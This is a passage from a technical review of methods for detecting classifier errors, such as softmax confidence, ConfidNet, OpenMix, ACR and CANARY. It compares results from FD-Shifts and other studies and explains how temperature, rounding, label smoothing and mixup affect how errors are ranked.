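Changing accuracy before AUROC would lower these shares by at most six points. On CIFAR-10, FMFP produced an equally accurate classifier whose errors were easier to find. On CIFAR-100, most of the gain from both FMFP and OpenMix came from higher accuracy. A wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 gives similar shares for FMFP (38%) and OpenMix (16%). On TinyImageNet, ranking accounts for 13% of FMFP's gain with a ResNet-18 and 26% with a ResNet-50.

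Zhu and colleagues reran CRL from its developers' published code, so the CRL rows are also an independent check. CRL improved AUROC on all three of their CIFAR-10 networks but lowered accuracy by about half a point each time, and on DenseNet it did not improve AURC. It did worse on a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes. When the OpenMix team added CRL to two methods designed for such data, AURC worsened from 62.13 to 63.81 and from 58.45 to 62.06.

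Baselines copied from other papers can make a method look much better than it is. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, the OpenMix paper reports an AURC of 73.44, compared with 113.23 for the MSP and 108.46 for ConfidNet. Both higher figures come from the longer ConfidNet paper, whose classifier was less accurate (the difference between AURC and e-AURC implies about 67%, compared with 74% for OpenMix's). Moon and colleagues trained an ordinary VGG-16 to 73.49% accuracy, and its MSP had an AURC of 77.33. Compared with that MSP, OpenMix lowers AURC by about 4 rather than 40.

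### How label smoothing and mixup hide errors

Some common training methods improve accuracy or calibration but make errors harder to find. Label smoothing lowers the target for the true class from 1 to a value such as 0.91 and gives the other classes the remainder. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". Zhu and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the percentage of wrong predictions accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of correct ones.

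| Network | Training | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | AURC | Wrong predictions accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | Ordinary | 94.30 | 90.13 | 9.52 | 43.33 |
| ResNet-110 | Mixup | 94.69 | 86.21 | 16.27 | 40.71 |
| ResNet-110 | Label smoothing | 93.86 | 81.41 | 25.89 | 45.98 |
| Wide ResNet | Ordinary | 95.91 | 93.14 | 4.76 | 30.15 |
| Wide ResNet | Mixup | 96.71 | 90.79 | 5.30 | 29.68 |
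| Wide ResNet | Label smoothing | 95.92 | 83.59 | 17.24 | 34.78 |
| DenseNet | Ordinary | 94.78 | 93.14 | 5.66 | 38.64 |
| DenseNet | Mixup | 94.92 | 89.87 | 9.55 | 37.21 |
| DenseNet | Label smoothing | 94.56 | 82.79 | 20.31 | 41.77 |

Accuracy hardly changed for the wide ResNet with label smoothing, so the comparison is close to controlled. AUROC fell by almost ten points, and AURC more than tripled.

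The last column changed much less, and mixup even let through slightly fewer errors at this threshold, though its AUROC was worse on all three networks. This suggests that most of the harm is among confident predictions. On average, the wide ResNet's accepted errors scored higher than at least 38% of all correct predictions with label smoothing, compared with at most 23% with ordinary training. Label smoothing would therefore matter little to an operator who accepts nearly every prediction, but it could do serious harm to one who trusts only the most confident half.

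Zhu and colleagues propose that these methods lower confidence on all images and erase information about how hard each one is. With a target of 0.91, the loss penalizes an easy image for reaching 0.999, just as it penalizes a hard one for staying at 0.80. Easy and hard images therefore move towards the same score, which lets errors mix with correct predictions. They show that the average confidence of correct predictions falls during training with these methods. The OpenMix paper links a similar compression to tighter clusters in the network's features, where typical and doubtful members of a class lie closer together. This evidence fits the explanation but does not isolate the cause.

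The effect was weaker on CIFAR-100, where label smoothing lowered AUROC by 0.7 to 2.5 points. On the same dataset, mixup lowered the ResNet-110's AURC from 89.05 to 87.39 but raised its e-AURC from 49.71 to 53.38. AURC fell because the classifier's accuracy rose from 73.30% to 75.08%, which more than made up for the worse ranking.

Better calibration did not improve ranking either. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well, cut the same network's average calibration error from 14.98% to 5.66%, but its AUROC fell slightly, from 84.91 to 84.63.

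### Classifiers with several kinds of input

In March 2026, Liu, Dong and colleagues extended this work to classifiers that combine several inputs, in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*. Most of their tests use video together with optical flow, which records how parts of the picture move between frames. Each input has its own classifier, and another classifier makes the final prediction from both sets of features. They found that wrong final predictions are more likely than correct ones to have lower confidence than at least one of the single-input predictions.

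Their method, ACR, adds a loss for such cases:

½ [max(0, video confidence − final confidence) + max(0, flow confidence − final confidence)].

If the confidences are 0.9 for video, 0.5 for flow and 0.7 for the final prediction, the loss is 0.1. Training can reduce it by raising the final confidence or by lowering the video classifier's. Raising the final confidence seems risky, because low confidence on conflicting inputs is a useful warning. Liu and colleagues argue that training instead makes the single-input classifiers less overconfident.

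ACR also creates doubtful examples by swapping a block of features between video and flow. The larger the block, the more of the target goes to a reject class, as in OpenMix but without outside images. On HMDB51, a set of human action clips, the confidence loss alone lowered AURC from 29.56 to 24.48, swapping alone lowered it to 25.11, and the two together to 19.97.

ACR improved accuracy, AUROC and AURC on all four video data sets. By the AUGRC formula, better ranking accounts for between 35% and 82% of the gain. A test on HMDB51 with lighter video networks happened to give ACR and ordinary training the same accuracy:

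| Training | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.40 | 88.17 | 31.77 |
| ACR | 85.40 | 90.00 | 27.73 |
| CRL | 82.55 | 89.09 | 37.13 |
| OpenMix | 84.26 | 88.30 | 33.16 |
| Mixup | 83.12 | 87.29 | 41.12 |

The reported percentages imply that each classifier made 128 errors, so ACR's advantage here must come from ranking, but it rests on few errors. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, ACR accepted 66 errors and ordinary training accepted 75. The HAC data set is even smaller, with 39 errors for ordinary training and 33 for ACR. The tables don't report variation across repeated runs, and the results come from ACR's own developers.

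These experiments test the older methods independently, with mixed results. In the main tests, CRL and OpenMix each had a lower AURC than ordinary training on three of the four data sets, the exception being Kinetics-600. With the lighter networks, both ranked errors slightly better than ordinary training but lost enough accuracy to end up with a worse AURC.

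## Do trained detectors still win when all are compared on equal terms?

Most of the gains in the last two sections come from tests that a method's own developers ran. For their 2022 benchmark, FD-Shifts, Jaeger and colleagues trained the competing methods themselves, kept the settings as similar as they could, and tested on a wider range of images. The methods included three trained detectors: ConfidNet, the confidence branch of DeVries and Taylor, and the abstention output of Deep Gamblers. They concluded that no method from the literature beats the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures, although two of the three detectors beat it by a wide margin on one data set.

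### How FD-Shifts compares methods

Jaeger and colleagues trained classifiers on six image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers), iWildCam (photographs from automatic wildlife cameras), BREEDS (ImageNet photographs sorted into 13 broad categories) and CAMELYON (tissue slides with or without a tumour). They used a small convolutional network for SVHN, a VGG-13 for the CIFAR sets and a ResNet-50 for the rest.

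They tested the detectors on four kinds of images, though not every collection has all four:

- familiar images from the same source as the training data
- known classes in an unfamiliar form, such as slides from another hospital or kinds of animal missing from training
- images with one of 15 types of artificial damage, at five strengths
- images of new classes, some close to the known ones and some from an unrelated data set

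The tests with new classes excluded familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so they measure only whether a detector separates images of new classes from correctly classified familiar ones. All other tests count every error. The main measure was AURC, usually averaged over five training runs. CAMELYON had ten runs because its results vary a lot, and BREEDS had two.

Jaeger and colleagues set aside 1,000 images for tuning and used them to decide, for each method, whether to train the classifier with dropout. The table gives the AURC on familiar images, multiplied by 1,000.

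| Data | MSP | ConfidNet | Confidence branch | Abstention output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 143 | 95.8 | 101 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 8.30 | 9.71 | 11.0 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 5.04 | 33.8 | 4.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.32 | 5.22 | 5.39 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.81 | 7.27 | 5.68 |

All three detectors beat the MSP on CIFAR-10, by at most 7%, but did worse than it on iWildCam, BREEDS and CIFAR-100. On CAMELYON, ConfidNet's AURC was half the MSP's and the abstention output did slightly better still, but the confidence branch's AURC was more than three times the MSP's.

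The "softmax baseline" in the conclusion covers both the ordinary MSP and the MSP after averaging 50 passes with dropout. The averaged version had a lower AURC than the ordinary one on the familiar images of all six collections, so part of the baseline's success comes from a score that needs 50 times the computation.

### ConfidNet and the MSP on the same classifier

ConfidNet leaves the classifier's predictions alone, so a clean comparison should be possible. But the first table doesn't always provide one. On iWildCam and CIFAR-100, the tuning step chose a classifier without dropout for the MSP and one with dropout for ConfidNet. Jaeger and colleagues give further MSP results in a separate test of rounding errors, and the accuracies there match those of the dropout classifiers. With those figures, we can compare both scores on what appears to be the same classifier:

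| Data | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ConfidNet | AURC, MSP | AURC, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 76.0 | 87.5 | 70.8 | 69.0 | 143 |
| BREEDS | 92.7 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 8.19 | 8.30 |
| CAMELYON | 94.0 | 89.2 | 95.6 | 10.1 | 5.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3 | 87.3 | 88.9 | 77.4 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | 93.7 | 94.2 | 5.62 | 5.32 |
| SVHN | 96.1 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 4.85 | 4.81 |

ConfidNet now beats the MSP on CIFAR-100. It lost in the first table only because the MSP there came from a more accurate classifier, with an accuracy of 75.1%. That classifier with its plain MSP still lets through slightly fewer errors than ConfidNet does. Across the six data sets in the second table, ConfidNet has one large win, two small wins, two ties and one very large loss.

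ConfidNet's loss to the MSP on iWildCam looks like a failure of training, because its head could at least have learned to copy the MSP. ConfidNet reached an AUROC of only 70.8, compared with 87.5 for the MSP. Its head trained for 5 passes through the iWildCam data, plus 3 for fine-tuning, compared with 200 and 20 on the CIFAR sets. Short training can't be the whole explanation, because ConfidNet had its best result on CAMELYON, where the head trained for only 3 passes, plus 1 for fine-tuning, over about twice as many images. Jaeger and colleagues also found that ConfidNet's quality varied a lot from one pass to the next.

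The win on CAMELYON is the best evidence in the benchmark that a head can detect something the softmax misses. However, the classifier could also be improved. Averaging 50 dropout passes raised its accuracy from 94.0% to 95.2% and lowered the AURC to 6.93. A classifier trained with the Deep Gamblers loss, again averaged over dropout passes, reached 96.5%. Without using the abstention output, its softmax score had an AURC of 4.30, which is better than ConfidNet's 5.04.

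The same combination had the lowest AURC of all the methods with convolutional networks on BREEDS, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This suggests that the Deep Gamblers loss can help the classifier more than its extra output helps the detector. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) cites a similar finding. Feng and colleagues (2023) found that some leading methods that retrain the classifier gave better selective classification when the retrained network's MSP replaced the added confidence output.

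### Results away from the training data

A detector that does well on familiar images may do badly on unfamiliar ones. This table gives the AURC, again multiplied by a thousand, for six of the shifted tests.

| Training data and test | MSP | ConfidNet | Confidence branch | Abstention output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON, slides from another hospital | 143 | 132 | 282 | 218 |
| iWildCam, new camera locations | 69.5 | 144 | 100 | 88.8 |
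| CIFAR-100, unseen kinds within known categories | 230 | 232 | 241 | 376 |
| CIFAR-10, damaged images | 93.0 | 88.8 | 97.5 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers as new classes | 429 | 427 | 420 | 422 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers as new classes | 533 | 552 | 617 | 520 |

On familiar slides, the abstention output had the lowest AURC of any convolutional method, so a hospital choosing its detector on those slides would have picked it. On slides from another hospital, that system did much worse than the plain MSP, mainly because its classifier's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 69.5%. The abstention output also had a lower AUROC than the MSP, at 65.6 against 71.2. ConfidNet kept a small advantage over the MSP, with an AUROC of 73.6.

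The differences in the last two rows are larger than they look, because even a perfect ordering has an AURC of about 409 when house numbers make up about three quarters of the test images. The MSP is about 20 above that minimum and the confidence branch about 12. This advantage fits the branch's original purpose of finding novel inputs, but it didn't carry over to the classifier trained on CIFAR-100. There, the branch separated house numbers from correct predictions with an AUROC of 74.8, compared with 88.4 for the MSP.

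### The medical-image test

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) reached a similar conclusion from different data in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*. They compared nine confidence scores on six tasks: colon tissue, kidney cells, organs in CT scans, pneumonia in chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and diabetic eye disease. The scores included the MSP, DOCTOR, ConfidNet, dropout, ensembles and TrustScore. TrustScore compares an image's distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class with its distance to the nearest one of any other class.

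To separate better ranking from better classification, they trained every classifier with the same amount of dropout, although only the dropout score used it at test time. Their main measures were AUROC and the share of errors missed when the system wrongly flags 20% of correct predictions. Published comparisons sometimes take the MSP from a network trained without dropout, which mixes the effect of the training method with that of the score.

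No score beat the softmax baseline consistently. Ensembles raised accuracy (from 90.2% to 92.1% on the CT scans) but did not consistently rank the remaining errors better. TrustScore did well on some tasks but clearly worse than the baseline on kidney cells and chest X-rays. On those two tasks, the classes overlapped more in the network's features, so distances between images were probably less informative.

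These results are weaker evidence against trained heads than against the other scores. Bernhardt and colleagues left out ConfidNet's fine-tuning step, which had supplied more than half of its gain on CIFAR-100 in the original paper. They also excluded ConfidNet when they repeated the experiments with two other kinds of network, because it required too much computation. The ultrasound test set has only about 156 images and the classifier was 74% accurate, so each run has only about 40 errors to detect.

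The baseline itself was far from good enough. Its AUROC was above 0.75 on every task, but at the 20% false-alarm rate the systems missed a very high share of errors on most tasks.

Ensembles did better in a larger-scale comparison. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What classifiers know what they don't?*, tested eight algorithms on ImageNet with both familiar and unfamiliar classes. The two best were MIMO, which trains several predictors inside one network, and ensembles of ordinarily trained classifiers. Both combine several predictions, so they take more compute to train and are harder to add than a new score for an existing classifier.

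### How rounding can spoil the baseline

In some papers, detectors may have beaten the MSP only because the computer rounded it. The largest standard 32-bit floating-point number below 1 is about 0.99999994, so the softmax gives exactly 1 when the top logit leads every other by more than about 17. In a two-class problem, leads of 18 and 25 give the other class probabilities of about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹¹, but both predictions get an MSP of 1, so it can't be used to rank them.

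Jaeger and colleagues found that this happens often with a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They took a ViT already trained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on each data set, and computed its MSP with both 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

| Network and data | Predictions rounded to 1 (32-bit) | AUROC, 32-bit | AUROC, 64-bit | AURC, 32-bit | AURC, 64-bit |
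|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 82% | 85.9 | 94.9 | 3.48 | 0.95 |
| ViT, BREEDS | 53% | 88.9 | 94.4 | 4.56 | 1.89 |
| ViT, SVHN | 47% | 83.6 | 88.1 | 8.76 | 5.48 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 30% | 90.1 | 90.3 | 14.95 | 14.23 |
| VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 93.7 | 93.7 | 5.62 | 5.62 |

The nine-point drop on CIFAR-10 also shows how confident the transformer's mistakes can be. AUROC compares every right prediction with every wrong one, and each tie lowers it by at most half a pair, so rounding must have tied at least 18% of the pairs. At least 18% of the classifier's errors therefore had an MSP that rounded to exactly 1.

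A rival score that skips the softmax avoids this problem, so it can look better than it is. On the same CIFAR-10 transformer, the largest raw logit had an AUROC of 92.8, which is almost seven points above the 32-bit MSP but two points below the 64-bit MSP. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit numbers or dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax. They used 64-bit numbers for the main FD-Shifts results, so rounding does not explain the wins and losses above.

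### Why temperature can change the ranking

A temperature above 1 makes the softmax less extreme and a temperature below 1 makes it sharper. Bernhardt and colleagues state that such rescaling cannot affect failure detection, because it changes only the threshold an operator should use. That is true for two classes. If the top logit leads the other by d, the MSP at temperature T is

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)),

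which rises with d at any temperature. The input with the larger lead always has the higher MSP.

With three classes it is no longer true. Consider these two inputs:

| Input | Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1.5, −9 | 0.622 | 0.514 |
| B | 2, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.670 | 0.415 |

By MSP, input B is the safer prediction at a temperature of 1, but input A is safer at a temperature of 4. A has one class close behind the top class and another that is almost impossible, while B has two classes that are both further behind the top than A's second class. At low temperatures, the MSP depends mostly on the gap between the top two logits, which is smaller for A. At high temperatures, it depends mainly on how far the top logit is above the average of all the logits, which is 3.83 for A and 0.93 for B.

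The temperature therefore determines how much the score depends on the runner-up and how much on all the other classes together. This can matter a lot with a thousand classes. Suppose the predicted class has a logit of 8, the runner-up has 2 and the other 998 classes have 0. At a temperature of 1, the MSP is 0.75, and nearly all of the remaining 0.25 is spread over the 998 classes with a logit of 0. On another input, the top two logits are 9 and 7.3, and the rest are again 0. Its MSP is slightly higher, at 0.77, although its runner-up is much closer to the predicted class. At a temperature of 0.5, the first MSP rises to 0.9999 and the second to 0.97, so the input with the weaker runner-up now has the higher score.

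### What tuning does for ImageNet classifiers

Evidence suggests that many published networks do need a lower temperature. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) fitted a temperature to each of 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public collections, using the usual method of making the true labels as probable as possible. This raised AUROC for most classifiers and lowered it for some. AUROC tended to rise when the fitted temperature was below 1 and fall when it was above 1.

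They also tested dropout on these networks, using the entropy of the softmax averaged over 30 passes as the score. This score consistently had a lower AUROC than the ordinary MSP, so the advantage that averaging had in FD-Shifts doesn't seem to be general.

Cattelan and Silva tested 84 ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 images to tune each score and 45,000 to measure it, and repeated this for ten random splits. EfficientNet-V2-XL was one of the most accurate networks but had the worst AUROC. Its error rate never fell below 5%, even when it accepted only its most confident predictions. They asked whether a better score could detect the errors of a network like this, or whether the network lacks the information needed to detect them.

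Their best method, logit normalization, first subtracts the average logit from every logit. It then divides the largest result by a measure of the overall size of the logits, called the p-norm. With z₁ to z_K for the logits after the subtraction, the score is

z_max / (|z₁|^p + … + |z_K|^p)^(1/p).

With p set to 4, an input with centred logits of 4, −1, −1, −1 and −1 scores 0.996. An input with 4, 3, −2, −2 and −3 scores 0.868, because its other logits are larger in magnitude. Doubling all the logits changes neither score. A high p gives the smaller logits little weight, and p is the only setting to tune.

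Cattelan and Silva divide each score's e-AURC by that of a random score, so 0 means a perfect ordering and 1 means chance. The table gives their results for EfficientNet-V2-XL and for VGG16, an older and less accurate network.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| MSP, temperature fitted to the labels' probability | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP, temperature chosen for the lowest AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
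| Top logit minus the second, no tuning | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Largest logit, no tuning | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Largest logit after normalization | 0.169 | 0.202 |

The network's logits contained the information about its errors. With normalization, EfficientNet-V2-XL could accept 55.3% of images at a 2% error rate, while the MSP could not reach that error rate at any coverage. On VGG16, no method improved meaningfully on the MSP.

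How researchers choose the temperature matters almost as much as whether they use one. They usually fit it for good calibration, but choosing it by AURC aims directly for a good ranking. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, the usual fit closed only about a third as much of the gap as the temperature Cattelan and Silva chose by AURC.

Of the 84 networks, 58 gained at least 0.01 from tuning. If we count the others as zero, the average gain was 0.037 for the usual temperature, 0.058 for a temperature chosen by AURC, and 0.069 for normalization. Without tuning, DOCTOR's sum of squares gained less than 0.01 on every network.

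Normalization also needs few labels. It came close to its best result on ImageNet with fewer than 500 tuning images, or less than one for every two classes. The same setting also worked on damaged images. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.8% on the original test images to 58.9% at the second of five levels of damage. To restore 80.8% accuracy on the images it accepted, it could accept only the most confident 52.3% using MSP, compared with 58.6% using normalization.

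Cattelan and Silva found that the networks that gained most tended to be underconfident. They suspect the cause is training with softened labels, as in the common methods label smoothing and mixup. Consistent with this, both methods lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues described in the previous section. Some of the harm may therefore be repairable without retraining, though Cattelan and Silva did not isolate the cause.

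FD-Shifts used the MSP with a temperature of 1, so tuning could have changed some of the results, but not ConfidNet's win on CAMELYON. That task has only two classes, so changing the temperature can't change how the MSP ranks inputs. Centring and normalizing the logits wouldn't help either, because two centred logits are always equal and opposite, so every input would get the same score.

### Heads on newer classifiers

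FD-Shifts and the medical test, both from 2022, attached their trained heads only to convolutional networks. Replacing the network improved on the MSP's original results far more than any head did. On CIFAR-100, the pretrained vision transformer lowered the MSP's AURC from 70.2 to 14.2, mostly because accuracy rose from 75% to 92%. Jaeger and colleagues didn't train ConfidNet, the confidence branch or the abstention output on the transformer. Rabanser and Papernot tested a loss predictor on the CIFAR sets in 2025, but they used a ResNet-18, so their results don't show whether trained heads beat the MSP on a transformer either.

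It is hard to guess how a head would do on such a network. A pretrained transformer may have richer features than its last layer uses, which would help the head, but it also makes fewer mistakes for the head to learn from. The CIFAR-10 transformer in FD-Shifts was 98.8% accurate, so it would misclassify only about 60 of 5,000 held-out images, compared with about 280 for the convolutional network. A head would have to fit thousands of weights using those 60 errors, while tuning a temperature or a value of p means fitting only one number. A fair test would give both methods the same held-out labels, compute the MSP with 64-bit numbers and choose its temperature to minimize AURC.

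## What does the softmax score miss?

A confidence score is worth adding to the maximum softmax probability (MSP) if it helps separate right from wrong predictions that have similar MSPs, even if it ranks errors worse than the MSP overall. Suppose two photographs both have an MSP of 0.95, but the classifier is right about only one. A noisy copy of the MSP might reach an AUROC of 0.80 on a whole test set, yet it would order these two photographs at random. Another score might reach only 0.55, because it contains no information about most images, and still improve on the MSP's ranking when combined with it, if it is low for some of the confident errors.

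Most of the comparisons so far can't show what the softmax score misses, because they test each score as an alternative to the maximum softmax probability (MSP). RED was an exception because it learns a correction to the MSP.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested Trust Score, the 2018 method based on distances to training examples, on ImageNet classifiers with altered or unusual images. Its average AUROC was lower than the MSP's on a ViT-B/16 vision transformer (0.826 versus 0.854) and an EfficientNet-B4 (0.807 versus 0.832). But on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard for classifiers, Trust Score did better than the MSP on a ConvNeXt-B network (0.734 versus 0.698). Distances between features can evidently reveal something that the MSP misses, even if they are a poor replacement for it.

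### How CANARY adds a distance to the MSP

Shin and Kim's own method, CANARY, leaves the classifier unchanged and combines its MSP with a distance. It works on the penultimate features, which are 768 numbers per image in ViT-B/16:

1. **Remove the main directions.** Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. CANARY removes the top 512 and keeps what remains, called the residual.
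2. **Measure the distance to the predicted class.** If the classifier predicts "cat", CANARY compares the image's residual with those of the training cats that the classifier got right. The score is the distance to the 100th nearest.
3. **Convert both scores to percentiles.** An MSP higher than that of 40% of the correct validation predictions becomes 0.4. A distance larger than 90% of theirs becomes 0.1, so that a high number always means a more trustworthy prediction.
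4. **Combine them with one weight.** The final score is w ln(MSP percentile) + (1 − w) ln(distance percentile).

With the percentiles in step 3, a w of 0.95 gives a combined score equivalent to a percentile of 0.37, just below the MSP's 0.4, while a w of 0.70 gives one equivalent to 0.26. Shin and Kim choose the w that gives the highest AUROC on clean validation images and use it in all other tests.

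CANARY therefore learns only one number, w, instead of an auxiliary head. It needs the classifier's errors only to tune w, so it is largely unaffected by the shortage of errors that limits trained heads. But it has to store the training residuals, which take about 0.6 gigabytes for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Shin and Kim cite ConfidNet as related work but don't include it in their 19 baselines, so the results can't show whether a trained head would use the same features better.

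### Larger gains where the MSP is weaker

The main test used 77 sets of shifted images for each network. In 75 of the sets, ImageNet photographs have one of 15 kinds of artificial damage at one of five strengths. The other two sets are ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. ImageNet-R contains paintings and other renditions of the classes. The table gives average AUROC over the 77 sets and lists the networks in order of how well their MSP ranks errors on clean images. DINOv2 learned its features without labels.

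| Network | MSP, clean images | Weight on MSP | MSP, shifted images | CANARY, shifted images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8783 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8757 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 |
| DINOv2 | 0.8737 | 0.95 | 0.8519 | 0.8538 | 0.0019 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8714 | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| Swin-B | 0.8607 | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 |
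| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8482 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

The gain shrinks steadily as the MSP improves. Even the largest gain, on EfficientNet-B4, is modest: the share of pairs in which a wrong prediction ranks above a right one falls from 16.8% to 15.9%. On ViT-B/16, that share falls by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 with the same pretraining data but different fine-tuning, to check that this pattern was not just a difference between architectures. The version with the weaker MSP gained 0.0042, compared with 0.0008 for the other. It was also the more accurate classifier, so low accuracy does not explain its larger gain. However, fine-tuning may also have changed the features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of MSP quality.

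Some of the gain may come from correcting for an unsuitable softmax temperature, a fault that Cattelan and Silva fixed in some ImageNet networks using only the logits. None of CANARY's 19 baselines is an MSP with a tuned temperature. If EfficientNet-B4 and Swin-B have this fault, tuning the temperature might provide part of CANARY's advantage without any distances. Combining the distance with a tuned MSP would show how much the distance adds.

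CANARY's AUROC matched or beat the MSP's in 379 of 385 tests (77 for each of five networks, excluding DINOv2) and was never more than 0.0002 lower. The tests are far from independent, since 375 of them use damaged versions of the same photographs. CANARY also puts a weight of 0.95 on the MSP, so the distance can do little to lower the AUROC.

The same caution can limit the benefit, because a weight chosen on clean images cannot shift towards the distance when a new kind of image makes the MSP less reliable. CANARY's gains were larger on ImageNet-R than on most of the damaged photographs, and it raised EfficientNet-B4's AUROC on ImageNet-R from 0.813 to 0.841. But fDBD, a detector based on the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, reached 0.851 without using the MSP. It beat CANARY on ImageNet-R on all five main networks, although it was worse than the MSP on average over the 77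 sets.

### Why distances between classes add so little

The MSP is a single number, so it cannot describe everything in the features. For any given image, ViT-B/16's MSP changes fastest along one direction in the 768-dimensional feature space. Small steps at right angles to it, in the other 767 dimensions, leave the MSP almost unchanged. Shin and Kim call this a structural blind spot, though every smooth score has one, including the exact probability that the prediction is right. Those other dimensions could hold extra information, but Shin and Kim accept that only experiments can show whether they do.

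Their experiments on ViT-B/16 compared an image's distance from training images of the predicted class with its distance from training images in general. Used alone, the class-specific distance had an AUROC 5.6 points higher, but the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points when each distance was combined with the MSP.

Their explanation is that training has already made the last layer separate the classes. An image that lies between cats and dogs is far from typical cats, but it also gets a low MSP, so its distance from the cats adds little information. A detector can add to the MSP by measuring whether the image looks normal for its predicted class in ways that don't help distinguish that class from the others.

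How well a score performs by itself can therefore be a poor guide to how much it adds to the MSP. On ViT-B/16, the residual distance had an AUROC of about 0.75, but adding it to the MSP raised the AUROC by only 0.0008 on the shifted sets. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the distance had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.57, yet adding it raised the average AUROC on damaged images by 0.0044, from 0.7915 to 0.7959.

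CANARY's first step, which removes the directions that mainly separate classes, follows from this explanation but matters little for accuracy. When Shin and Kim varied the number of removed directions from none to 90% of the total, the combined AUROC changed by at most 0.0021 on any of the five main networks. On Swin-B, it changed by less than 0.001 between removing none and removing 512, so nearly all of the 0.0079 gain remains without this step. They argue that the combination ignores the repeated information whether or not CANARY removes it first. That fits their explanation, but it contradicts their stronger claim that a distance can add to the MSP only after the main directions are removed. The step does shorten the stored vectors, from 768 numbers to 256 for ViT-B/16.

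The choice of distance matters more. Shin and Kim also used the same percentiles and weighting rule to combine the MSP with a reconstruction error, which measures how poorly a few main directions reproduce the features, regardless of class. This combination was worse than the MSP alone in six of eight tests, and on ViT-B/16 one version lowered AUROC from 0.854 to 0.831. But on DINOv2, another version reached 0.8553, slightly better than CANARY's 0.8538.

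CANARY cannot catch an error if the image looks like a typical member of the wrong class. The image's residual is then close to those of the training images, so the distance is too small to flag the error.

### When a distance makes the ranking worse

Adding a distance to the MSP clearly worsened error detection in a smaller experiment. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 to 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and measured how far each image's features lay from the centre of its predicted class. A logistic regression then combined this distance with the MSP and the entropy of the softmax output, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. The table gives results on the 10,000 test images, 708 of which the classifier got wrong.

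| Score | AUROC | Errors among the most trusted 50% | Errors among the most trusted 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.9230 | 8 | 283 |
| Distance | 0.8224 | 48 | 461 |
| MSP and entropy | 0.9235 | 8 | 282 |
| MSP, entropy and distance | 0.8814 | 34 | 286 |

Almost all the damage is among confident predictions. An operator who accepts 90% of the images would hardly notice it, but one who accepts only half would let through about four times as many errors.

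The worse ranking also made it harder to guarantee a low error rate. Gogulapati used a labelled calibration set to choose thresholds that, with 95% confidence, keep errors among accepted predictions below 5%. With 1,000 calibration images, the MSP threshold accepted 84.8% of the test images and the three-signal threshold accepted 80.6%. With 250, the MSP threshold still accepted 70.8%, but no threshold on the three-signal score met this requirement.

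Despite these results, the distance may still have contained new information. The regression could have matched the two-signal score by giving the distance zero weight. It didn't, probably because it was fitted to predict the probability of an error, not to rank predictions. By the Brier score, which measures the squared error of those probabilities, the two combinations were almost equal, at 0.0533 without the distance and 0.0535 with it.

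Gogulapati suggests a mechanism but did not test it. Most MSPs on CIFAR-10 are clustered just below 1. The difference between 0.999 and 0.9999 may be a strong sign of which prediction is safer, but it is only about 1% of the standard deviation that the regression uses to scale the MSP. A typical difference in distance is therefore many times larger and can reverse the order of the two predictions. Entropy has the same problem. CANARY should be less vulnerable because its percentiles spread out the clustered values and its weight is tuned directly for AUROC.

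Gogulapati also estimated the class centres from 1,000 images, whereas Shin and Kim compared each image with individual neighbours from the whole ImageNet training set. ShiftGuard used only clean images and a network whose MSP already ranked errors well, so there was less to gain. The drop in AUROC is too large to be explained by the choice of test images, but ShiftGuard trained only one network, and another training run could give a different figure. The designs don't show which of these differences matters most, but combining Gogulapati's saved scores by CANARY's rule would be a simple check.

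### Does a stable prediction deserve more trust?

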